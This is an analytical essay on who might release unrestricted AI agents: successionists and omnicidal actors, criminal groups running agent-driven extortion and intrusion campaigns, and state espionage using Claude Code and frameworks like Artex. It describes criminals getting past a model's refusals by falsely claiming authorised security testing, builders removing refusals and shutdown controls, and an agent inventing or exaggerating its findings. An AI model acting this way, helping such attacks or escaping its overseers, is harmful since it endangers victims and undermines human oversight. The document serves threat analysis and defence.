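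Other successionists would accept only a successor that meets high standards. Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, organises symposiums on a "worthy successor". According to a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, his stated aim at one of them was an intelligence so wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. In his essay *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander asks whether AIs would be conscious, exist as distinct individuals, and care about art and curiosity. An OpenClaw agent that cancels a stranger's gym booking would fail such tests. A successionist who took them seriously would want years of research before releasing anything.

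Verdon goes further than most accelerationists do. He writes in his notes that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology and that intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to spread to the stars. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends him against the charge that he would accept an AI that killed everyone, saying that Verdon doesn't expect this to happen and thinks a world with less consciousness would be worse.

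People often confuse two other views with succession. Supporters of "handover" want humanity to survive but let a benevolent AI run things. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes this view as common among people working on AI in San Francisco. A handover would create an extremely unrestricted agent, though Alexander would allow it only after people were satisfied that the AI was fully aligned, meaning that it reliably wants what is good for them. The other view is that humans should turn themselves into something new, for example by uploading their minds to computers. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people who would accept the end of biological humanity reject succession because they want to be the successors. This is a good reason not to count only self-described successionists, but people who hope to live forever have a strong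 reason not to release an agent that might kill them.

### Humanity should be destroyed

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists reasons someone might want everyone dead: to punish humanity for genocide or environmental damage, to give AI a fresh start without human flaws, to end human suffering, or to feel the greatest possible power over others. It also mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which began in 1991 and asks people to stop having children. Even a sincere wish for extinction, then, doesn't always lead to violence.

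The philosopher Émile Torres sorts people who might act on such a wish into four broad types: believers in a religious apocalypse, radical environmentalists, people who follow a moral theory to an extreme conclusion, and individuals with private motives, such as the grudges of some mass shooters. The type affects which agents would appeal to them. An environmentalist who wants to save other species would have little use for an AI that covers the planet in data centres. Someone who wants to end all suffering might worry that AIs can suffer too. A person who wants AI to inherit the Earth would need an agent that survives without people. A vengeful individual might be satisfied with a destructive agent that stops working a week later.

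This is the only one of the four positions that gives someone a reason to build an agent in order to kill people. They would remove the agent's refusals and stop anyone else from shutting it down. But they may still want to keep close control over it themselves, because an agent that chose its own goals might choose something harmless.

### Dangers that need such people, and dangers that don't

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggests that technology may at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and cooperation. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. The hypothesis depends partly on people having diverse motives. Many want money, status or comfort, but a few, whom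 Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

Some dangers depend on a small number of people being willing to cause harm. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, most people never would, but a few hundred might, and that would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability. It can arise when causing moderate harm is extremely easy, or when causing extreme harm is only moderately easy.

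Other dangers need only ordinary self-interest. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors such as states have an incentive to do something devastating, such as striking before a rival does. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do a little damage for a small gain, as with pollution. Bostrom also describes accidents, in which even well-coordinated people go ahead because they misjudge the risk. A startup that drops approvals to win customers resembles Type 2b, where harm can add up without malice.

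Fines and liability can change the behaviour of people who want money, but Bostrom argues that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would fail against the apocalyptic residual even if everyone who used it were certain to get caught.

Persuasion would help less than one might expect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, or at least 8,000 people worldwide, though this is a guess. Suppose the number of them needed to devastate civilisation with some new technology could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. There is then a 65% chance that 8,000 people are enough. Persuading half of them lowers that chance only to 60%, because 4,000 people are still enough in most of the possible cases.

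Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom says little about what these people are like. He asks which experiences make someone become one of them, since the group's membership isn't fixed. He proposes that totalitarianism produces many, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, the physicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. If he is right, heavy surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch. His question is a good one, but a novel is weak evidence that totalitarianism has this effect.

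The behaviour of real killers gives some reason to doubt that many such people exist. *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, another forum discussion, opens by multiplying three guesses of 50% to get a one-in-eight chance that a malicious person would seize the world, assuming that AI improved very suddenly. One reply pointed out that a murderer who wanted to cause as much suffering as possible would already have better options than a mass shooting, yet people don't seem to use them. Another said that mass shooters typically have a traumatic past, a recent crisis and easy access to guns, but no abstract plan to maximise harm. The original poster answered that hardly anyone has ever had the means to cause harm on a world scale, so history can't rule such people out. That is true, but it doesn't justify an estimate as high as one in eight.

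### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the standard example of a group that did want destruction on a huge scale. It had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and recruited trained chemists and biologists. Bostrom mentions that it sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. It never came close to a nuclear weapon, and its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin are not known to have hurt anyone. But it made the nerve agent sarin and used it to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attacks injured thousands more.

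Compared with what Aum wanted, this was a failure. Its scientists had money and university degrees but lacked practical experience, and they worked in secret for a leader whom few followers dared to contradict. Someone trying to build a destructive agent faces fewer of these problems, because a downloaded model works on the first day and other people have already tested the scaffold. An agent meant to make a physical weapon would still run into many of Aum's difficulties, although it could help with planning and troubleshooting.

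The police also missed chances to stop the cult. After Matsumoto, investigators first suspected a local resident whose own wife had been poisoned, and police launched large raids on Aum's buildings only after the subway attack. Aum is a problem for Ćirković's idea too, because it grew up in a democracy, though he could reply that the cult was itself a small totalitarian society.

### Launches so far

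No accelerationist or successionist is known to have caused a disaster by launching an agent for ideological reasons. The closest cases have been small launches by people with mixed motives.

Andy Ayrey created Truth Terminal, the chatbot with a social media account, and presented it as part art and part research. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent supporter of e/acc, gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Someone else then created a joke cryptocurrency, which the chatbot promoted, and the chatbot's wallet was soon worth more than $1 million on paper. This is good evidence that a wealthy accelerationist will pay for an entertaining experiment in AI autonomy, but because Ayrey continued to oversee the chatbot, it is weak evidence of support for agents that escape human control.

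Automaton, an open-source project that advertises agents that don't need humans, is closer to an ideological launch, but its makers may just want customers or attention. ChaosGPT was given an apocalyptic goal, but its builder was apparently making a video. The most worrying evidence is still the account in *On the Loose* of people planning to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. People who are sure that computation can't be unsafe differ from Bostrom's apocalyptic residual because they don't expect anything terrible to happen.

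People with such beliefs have also founded at least one church. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship a godhead based on AI. Its founder, Anthony Levandowski, was a leading engineer of self-driving cars, so he had both money and technical skill. The church closed a few years later and never built its AI godhead.

### How many people hold these views

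Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers or the public on whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but their estimates don't show whether they would dread or welcome that outcome.

In the closest public poll, Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, 69% of 1,509 American adults were concerned about AI dominating humans in summer 2025, while 25% were not at all concerned. The poll has a similar limitation, because most of that 25% may think this won't happen.

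People who know the industry generally say that few want AI to replace humans. Teslo writes that support for succession doesn't seem common. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed many researchers at leading labs, told Qureshi much the same, but she has met prominent people who don't mind whether humans stay in charge. One worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be running things after AI overtakes them. Even Faggella seems to agree that the view is rare. When the former congressman Brad Carson told a symposium in New York that AI should remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson, according to Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*.

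Handover may have many more supporters. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours it. Teslo had been living in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay, so the estimate is only an impression.

### Mostly talk?

Most people in this group are no more able to build such agents than other hobbyists are. They post online, hold symposiums and argue on podcasts. One of e/acc's founders says in the transcript that they chose the name partly to tease effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that Sutton expects superintelligent agents to take several decades, so he seems unlikely to release one soon.

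The usual reply is that a few people in the right jobs are enough. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality quoted by Landymore, says that those who would favour AI over people are few but hold very influential positions. Google co-founder Larry Page once called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans over digital life, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*. In a social media post in October 2026, Musk, who has his own AI company, described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took the post as support for replacing humanity. The post doesn't say that humans should disappear, though, and a remark on social media is a poor guide to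 what a company will do.

Being well placed also makes a person easier to stop. The head of an AI company depends on engineers, investors and chip suppliers, many of whom would object to an agent meant to replace humans. An employee with access to a model's weights, however, could leak them without persuading anyone or paying for training. So the reply is most convincing for a few insiders and for leaders whose colleagues can't overrule them.

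Accelerationists can also influence what others build without launching an agent themselves. Sun says they have turned "doomer" into an insult, which discourages young researchers from working on safety and makes regulation harder to pass in Washington. That would make unrestricted agents of every kind more likely, including those that startups build for profit.

| View | Would punishment deter a builder? | What may work better |
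|---|---|---|
| Faster progress is good for people | Usually, if they have a company or career to lose | Liability, and good evidence about the risks |
| Restrictions concentrate power | Often, though some would see a fine as proof that they were right | Tests before release, and oversight that no single company controls |
| AI may rightly succeed humanity | Less reliably, since they may value the outcome more than their careers | Scrutiny by colleagues, and a high standard for any successor |
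| Humanity should be destroyed | Rarely | Denying them the means, and finding them early |

Denial reduces the number of successful attempts even when it deters nobody. Cutting the chance of success from 50% to 1% may not deter a believer who thinks success justifies any sacrifice, but it means, on average, 49 fewer successes in every 100 attempts.

Bostrom suggests screening job applicants while a dangerous technology is still in the hands of a few specialists, which is roughly the situation at the leading labs. But screening people for their opinions would work badly. Imagine a lab with 2,000 employees, of whom 40 would accept human replacement and one would act on it. Dismissing all 40 would punish 39 harmless people and teach everyone else to keep quiet. Requiring a second person's approval to copy a model's weights doesn't depend on knowing what anyone believes. A second person picked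 at random would accept human replacement only about 2% of the time, and would hardly ever be willing to help.

Labels also don't reliably predict whose side someone will take. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and criticised it for racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the danger. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. An accelerationist may have signed because they thought Anthropic was too powerful, while a safety researcher may have thought it was moving too fast. An assessor learns more from what a person has access to, what they have already launched, and who could stop them than from their label.

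## Criminal groups

Unlike most hobbyists and startups, criminals use agents to harm people deliberately, and some have already harmed a great many people. They mostly want money, which makes them easier to predict than someone who wants AI to replace humanity. They have reason to remove the limits that reduce their profits and keep the ones that protect the criminals themselves.

### Seventeen victims in a month

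Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless they paid, usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

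The agent did much of the work itself. It chose how to get into networks and which files to take. It then used the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could afford to pay, and wrote threats tailored to each one. It also drafted fallback plans, such as selling the data to other criminals or blackmailing an organisation's donors one by one.

The criminal had falsely told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. The closed model's refusals therefore did not prevent the campaign, though Anthropic later noticed and closed the accounts. Anthropic did not report how many victims paid, so it is unclear how much the campaign earned.

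### The September 2026 cases

A year later, Anthropic described several such campaigns, which it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. ShinyHunters, in the first row of the table, is a criminal group known for stealing data from large companies and demanding payment not to leak it.

| Who | Apparent motive | Targets | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Money | An airline, an energy company, software companies and their customers | Nearly all the work of taking login tokens from over 40 organisations in 34 hours |
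| A Russian-speaking extortionist | Money | Hotel booking and financial companies, then about 30 AI companies | Looked for weaknesses and tried to exploit them without supervision |
| A French-speaking hacktivist | Politics | 42 organisations, including political parties and media, with access gained to at least 14 | Searched for weaknesses, reviewed code and copied records |
| A group that included two Chinese undergraduates | Espionage, and perhaps careers | About 50 organisations, including government agencies | Looked for unknown software flaws while the operators were away |

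One of the affiliates went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software company and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliates also stole API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a paid model at the account holder's expense, and used one victim's key to run their own attacks for about three weeks.

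The Russian-speaking extortionist demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data, then turned to the AI industry to try to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed, but the attacker got the keys of a company that evaluates AI models. Criminals evidently want stronger models than the public can buy, and the outside companies that test those models are an obvious target.

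The hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, along with student records, some of them about children. One person then built a dark web site where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. Money does not appear to have been a motive.

The undergraduates are harder to classify. Anthropic calls their work espionage, and the group studied the networks of foreign governments, but one of the students was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group's agents worked around the clock in what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry. In one series of runs, they found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. The group kept the working exploits in a private collection. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone bought them, so "exploit business" may be too strong.

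Investigators used to treat a skilled attack as a sign that a government was behind it. Anthropic says skill is no longer a reliable sign, because a lone hacktivist, a criminal crew and Russian spies all ran campaigns with similar methods that until recently would have needed teams of specialists. Investigators now have to rely more on whom the attackers targeted and what they did with the data, though the undergraduates' case shows that even this evidence may not identify who was responsible.

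Criminals may do less damage than states even if the gap in skill between them is smaller. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) quotes Britain's cybersecurity chief as saying that hostile governments now account for most of the country's nationally significant incidents. Criminals may still hurt more people in total through attacks too small to count as nationally significant.

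### What one company can see

Anthropic says its published cases are notable and novel rather than typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a better guide to ordinary misuse. This Anthropic study covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. In 69% of them, people used Claude to develop malware and other attack tools. In only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, they used it to move through a network after breaking in. Most of these criminals used Claude as an assistant to prepare attacks, and a small minority used it as an agent to carry them out.

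That minority may be growing. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the increase. They also studied only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably leaves out many people who asked just one or two bad questions.

A company can also see only the misuse of its own models, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model at home may not appear in anyone's figures. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, says in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models take more expertise and computing power. The FBI found that Chinese models, mainly from DeepSeek, were the most common on the attacker-controlled systems it describes. These claims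 cover different attackers, and neither gives any model's share of criminal use overall.

Anthropic reported no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. Its safeguards may have worked, and it restricted access to Mythos. But criminals may also have found cheaper models good enough, or misused the stronger ones without getting caught. The lack of other reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that these models are hard to misuse.

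Press coverage can make the evidence look stronger than it is. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* retells the same cases from Anthropic's account, so the two count as one source.

### The rise in autumn 2026

Police and intelligence agencies can see more than any one AI company. On November 13 the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned about Artex, a free scaffold for testing the security of computer networks. A user sets a goal in ordinary language and Artex divides the work among agents, which can run on almost any model. Its developer published it in July 2026 for authorised tests, but criminals were using it by August.

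The victims included South Korean financial institutions, from which attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people. In some intrusions, the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI says people with minimal technical skill can use Artex to attack several organisations at once.

The FBI's first version also blamed Artex for an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing computers, and said that Artex had enabled access to more than 2,250 of their systems. The text that Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced six days later mentions only attempted sign-ins. If one attempt in 50 had succeeded, the attackers would have entered 45 systems rather than 2,250. Microsoft attributes this attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, so it may not belong among the criminal cases.

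Three staff members at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also describe a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September in a November 24 blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they blame attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of model access. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for later.

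The agency qualified its warning heavily. None of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, and the agents used ordinary security tools that a typical attacker could already get. The attacks also set off a lot of alarms, although future frameworks may set off fewer. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

Three weeks earlier, officials had said that AI was helping people find far more flaws, but that experts hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two statements may be compatible, because if criminals use agents to run attacks they used to run themselves, AI-assisted attacks can rise sharply while the total number of attacks changes much less.

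Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether criminals were behind a cyberattack on the European Commission, which the Commission noticed on October 22 and called an "AI-generated cyber campaign". The Commission named no culprit and knew of no ransom demand. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) says that the EU had never before reported an attack with an AI tool. Politico named the tool as Artex, but the Commission did not confirm this. According to Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days.

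The largest numbers come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal information to a regulator. They reported 830 cases of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 to 52. The total excludes financial and telecommunications firms.

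These are counts of reports, though, and one attack can lead to many of them. *Double Trouble* (2026) explains that a breach at a cloud provider can affect many of its customers at once. In November a single attack on a Japanese information service led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If 830 of those companies had filed separate reports, that attack would have produced as many reports as there were in all of October. *Double Trouble* says only that AI is thought to have played a part in many of the cases.

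People may also blame AI for unrelated failures. A run of outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several banks in the days around the FBI's alert, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking them to Artex. Still, British and American officials both describe more attacks from about the same time, and Japan's figures had been climbing since July. A real rise is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

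### Cheap attacks and small victims

Agents make crime more profitable mainly by making it cheaper. Anthropic argues that autonomy reduces the skill and labour each attack needs but barely changes the possible takings, so criminals can profit from victims who weren't worth attacking before. The figures below are invented and assume that one victim in ten pays.

| | Small firm | Large company |
|---|---|---|
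| Ransom | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Average takings per attack | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Average profit with people, at $10,000 per attack | −$8,000 | $40,000 |
| Average profit with agents, at $200 per attack | $1,800 | $49,800 |

The saving is $9,800 in both columns, but it changes the criminal's decision only about the small firm, since the large company was already worth attacking. Cheap agents are therefore likely to make the biggest difference to dentists, schools and local charities, which were often safe because they had too little to steal.

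### When a criminal would give up control

The same desire for profit gives criminals a reason to supervise their agents. In most of the cases Anthropic described in September 2026, people still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had taken and decided how to make money from it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) describes the autumn attacks similarly. The 2025 extortion campaign was more autonomous in that Claude also helped decide whom to attack.

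A ransomware attack known as JadePuffer shows what can go wrong when criminals rely on agents. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for unlocking them. According to Axios, a single hacker used agents for most of the attack, including the negotiation. But the model may have made up the Bitcoin address for the payment, and the agent had made the data unrecoverable when locking it. A victim who paid might have sent money to nobody and still lost the files. Future victims who heard about it would have less reason to pay.

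Whether supervision is worthwhile depends on how often an agent would spoil an attack without it. Suppose a person can check each attack for $100 and catch the mistakes that would spoil it. For the small firm above, checking pays if the agent would otherwise spoil more than 5% of attacks ($100 ÷ $2,000). For the large company, it pays above 0.2%. So criminals will probably stop supervising attacks on small victims first, and continue supervising those where the ransom is large.

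Choosing targets carefully also protects the criminal. Russian-speaking ransomware groups have long told their partners not to attack organisations in Russia, because local police may ignore crimes against foreigners but not crimes at home. In 2021 an attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages in the United States and led the federal government to pursue the group responsible, DarkSide, which then promised to vet its partners' targets. If a Russian group's agent attacked a Moscow hospital because its security was weak, the local police could go after the group.

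Full autonomy makes more sense for repetitive work in which mistakes matter little. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found one group using Artex to steal credentials for AI models, then using the stolen keys to run the agents that looked for more. This is close to an agent that covers its own costs, except that the victims pay. It needs no customers, so it avoids the difficulty that honest self-supporting agents have in finding paid work. People still own the operation and can stop it, so it falls well short of a self-sovereign agent.

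Someone who only wants to cause disruption has less need to supervise an agent, because they aren't trying to collect a payment or protect a reputation with victims. A political saboteur might let an agent attack any company in a hated industry, though the French-speaking hacktivist chose organisations connected with particular enemies.

More autonomy doesn't always mean more harm. Anthropic says that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins it found. Ranking criminals by how little they supervise their agents would therefore put some of the most dangerous ones near the bottom.

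### Criminals mostly adapt what others build

Few criminals need to build much. They take a scaffold published for security testing and connect it to a model they rent, download or use with a stolen key. Some write extra software, as the hacktivist did for the searchable site. Axios mentions "homegrown" models for sale on underground markets, but that label could also describe a modified open-weight model. None of the cases here involves a criminal group that trained a frontier model from scratch, and a group that can steal access to one has little reason to train its own.

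Criminals' capability depends heavily on what other people release. Those who use open-weight models are several months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, while those who steal a key to one of those models may be close to level with them. Criminals also benefit from work by people who mean well. Artex's developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and withdrew it on October 8, but copies, altered versions and a commercial edition remained available.

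The withdrawal seems to have done little to stop Artex's spread. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, and 7,596 of them first appeared in the data after October 8. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers. The count still suggests that restrictions on a dangerous scaffold should come before its first release. But testing tools also help defenders find their own weaknesses, which makes a general ban hard to justify.

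### Arrest, extradition and safe havens

Police catch some of these people. In November 2026 The Record reported the extradition of a Kazakh ransomware suspect from Italy. In January 2024 an American court sentenced a French member of ShinyHunters to three years in prison, after Morocco extradited him. Two years later, suspected affiliates were still using Claude in the group's style. A prison sentence stops one person for a while, but others can still use the group's methods and name.

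A criminal's risk of arrest grows with each attack, but it can stay low in a country that won't cooperate with foreign police. If each attack carries an independent 1% chance of arrest, the total chance is about 10% after ten attacks and about 87% after 200. If lack of cooperation cuts the chance to 0.01% per attack, the total after 200 attacks is only 2%. Russia and China do not extradite their own citizens, so arrest may depend on the suspect travelling abroad.

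Agents can make criminals both harder and easier to catch. A lone criminal with agents has fewer accomplices who could inform the police. But agents also give hacking skills to people who may not know how to hide. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of a server used in the thefts, and researchers told Axios that many early AI-assisted attackers made similar basic mistakes. The evidence may be skewed toward careless criminals, since careful ones are less likely to appear in reports.

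Seizing a criminal's money works even when police can't arrest the criminal. Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in Bitcoin, and American investigators recovered about $2.3 million of it the following month. The public record of Bitcoin transactions helps investigators trace a payment, but to seize it they still need control of the wallet or help from an exchange. Seizure is less effective against someone who sells stolen data in many small deals, and it has no effect on a hacktivist who never asked for money.

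### Resellers and stolen keys

Resellers of model access are a more promising target than individual hackers, because one reseller may supply hundreds of them. Some resellers also defraud their customers. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent buyers' requests to a different model, and stole their login details to sell to other resellers. Such fraud makes the illegal market less reliable for criminals. Shutting down resellers would push some criminals towards open-weight models, which take more skill to use, and cut them off from the best closed models.

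Owners of API keys can take the simpler step of setting a monthly spending limit. If 20 agents shared a stolen key and each used $100 of computing a day, they would run up a bill of $42,000 in three weeks. A limit of $1,000 would stop them in half a day. The hacktivist kept going for a month by switching among many stolen keys, so limits work best if most customers set them, and providers could make them the default.

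### Why better defence may protect without deterring

JadePuffer began with a system that hadn't been patched even though a fix was available, according to Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER the emergence of agentic AI in ransomware operations*. This supports the British agency's view that ordinary precautions would prevent most attacks. They can't prevent all of them, because some attacks exploit flaws that don't have a fix yet. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw against at least four websites.

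Better defence may also deter less than it used to. In the invented example, a $10,000 attack on the large company is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above 2%. If agents cut the cost to $200, the break-even chance falls to 0.04%. A company that reduced the chance of payment from 10% to 1% would once have been a bad target. With agents, it would still be attacked, though it would be a tenth as likely to pay.

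A noisy attack is easier to stop only if somebody responds in time. An alarm at midnight on Saturday is little use if the attack takes three hours and the staff return on Monday. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) recommends having systems automatically cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, with people reviewing the decision afterwards. This will sometimes lock out an innocent employee, but that is usually a much smaller problem than losing the customer database.

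British officials disagree somewhat about whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI. One of the agency's technology chiefs expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable. According to the agency's annual review, defenders have the lasting advantage because they own the systems and can change them. Both may be right, but the defenders' advantage does little for a small organisation that has no security staff.

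The 2025 extortionist's victims included religious institutions, and few churches can pay someone to watch their network overnight. The British government plans to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches caused by insecure products. Liability would give companies that sell software to churches a reason to install security updates automatically.

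## States

States have more money than the other groups, and their spies and soldiers have many uses for an agent that doesn't refuse. Governments also write the laws and employ the police, so they don't have to hide from them as criminals do, and they can exempt themselves from rules that bind everyone else. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

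Most governments want to control what they build, and a general who can't call off an attack has lost control of it. States are therefore more likely to remove limits that someone else imposed, such as a supplier's refusals, than to give up their own means of stopping an agent.

### What different states can do

The companies that train the most capable models are in the United States and China, which also have most of the world's AI computing power. Many other governments can adapt open-weight models. Almost any government can also use criminals, contractors or volunteers as proxies. A government may do more than one of these, so the table describes ways of getting an agent rather than fixed groups of countries.

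| How the state gets an agent | What autonomy offers it | What restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| Has companies that train frontier models | Speed and scale, because it can run thousands of agents at once | Commanders' wish to stay in charge, and fear of escalation with a nuclear rival |
| Adapts open-weight models | Extra labour for a small spy service, and weapons that still work when a stronger enemy cuts communications | Fear of retaliation, and dependence on foreign chips |
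| Relies on proxies | Deniability, and skills its own staff may lack | Fear that a proxy will pick its own targets or keep the tools |

If an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone can carry on only if it is autonomous. Autonomy also helps a software agent inside a closed computer network, because any message to its operator could reveal it.

Governments that depend on another country's hosted models have a further reason to prefer open weights, because that country can't cut off access to a model they have already downloaded. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and Indian developers lost access overnight, according to Constantin.

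### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

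Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in and the final choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

Ten minutes of review for every four hours of work is about 4% of the total time, well below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic attributes to people overall. But those ten minutes included the decision to attack, so the share of work an agent does is a poor measure of how much control its operator has given up. The need for approval also did little to limit the campaign's scale, since a person who needs ten minutes every four hours could in principle supervise 24 such attacks.

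Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. Some of the passwords it claimed to have obtained didn't work, and some of its supposedly important discoveries were already public. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers questioned how autonomous the campaign had been. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called it a hybrid of human direction and advanced automation, and said that existing tools could achieve similar savings. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University,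 thought the attacks were trivial but worried that an AI had coordinated them largely by itself.

Others distrusted Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a supporter of open models, accused the company of using dubious research to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. Anthropic sells closed models, and its report contained no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would have let other companies look for the same group. These are good reasons to treat the 80 to 90% as a rough estimate by an interested party, but weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign happened, because admitting that spies had used Claude for weeks was bad publicity.

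China didn't need AI to spy on foreign networks. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* reports that Chinese hackers had kept access to much of America's critical infrastructure for years. An intelligence service with thousands of skilled staff gains mostly speed and extra labour from an agent, whereas a lone criminal may gain skills they lack.

### Malware that agents rebuilt

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an operation it calls GTG-20006, which used AI for more of the routine work. At least one of the operators spoke Russian, and the targets resembled those of Russian state espionage. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

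The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies, think tanks and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They copied emails from at least eight organisations and targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. They were especially interested in drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-parts manufacturers, stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days figuring out how it worked.

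Some targets had no obvious connection to the war. The operators took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, along with registration data on over half a million companies.

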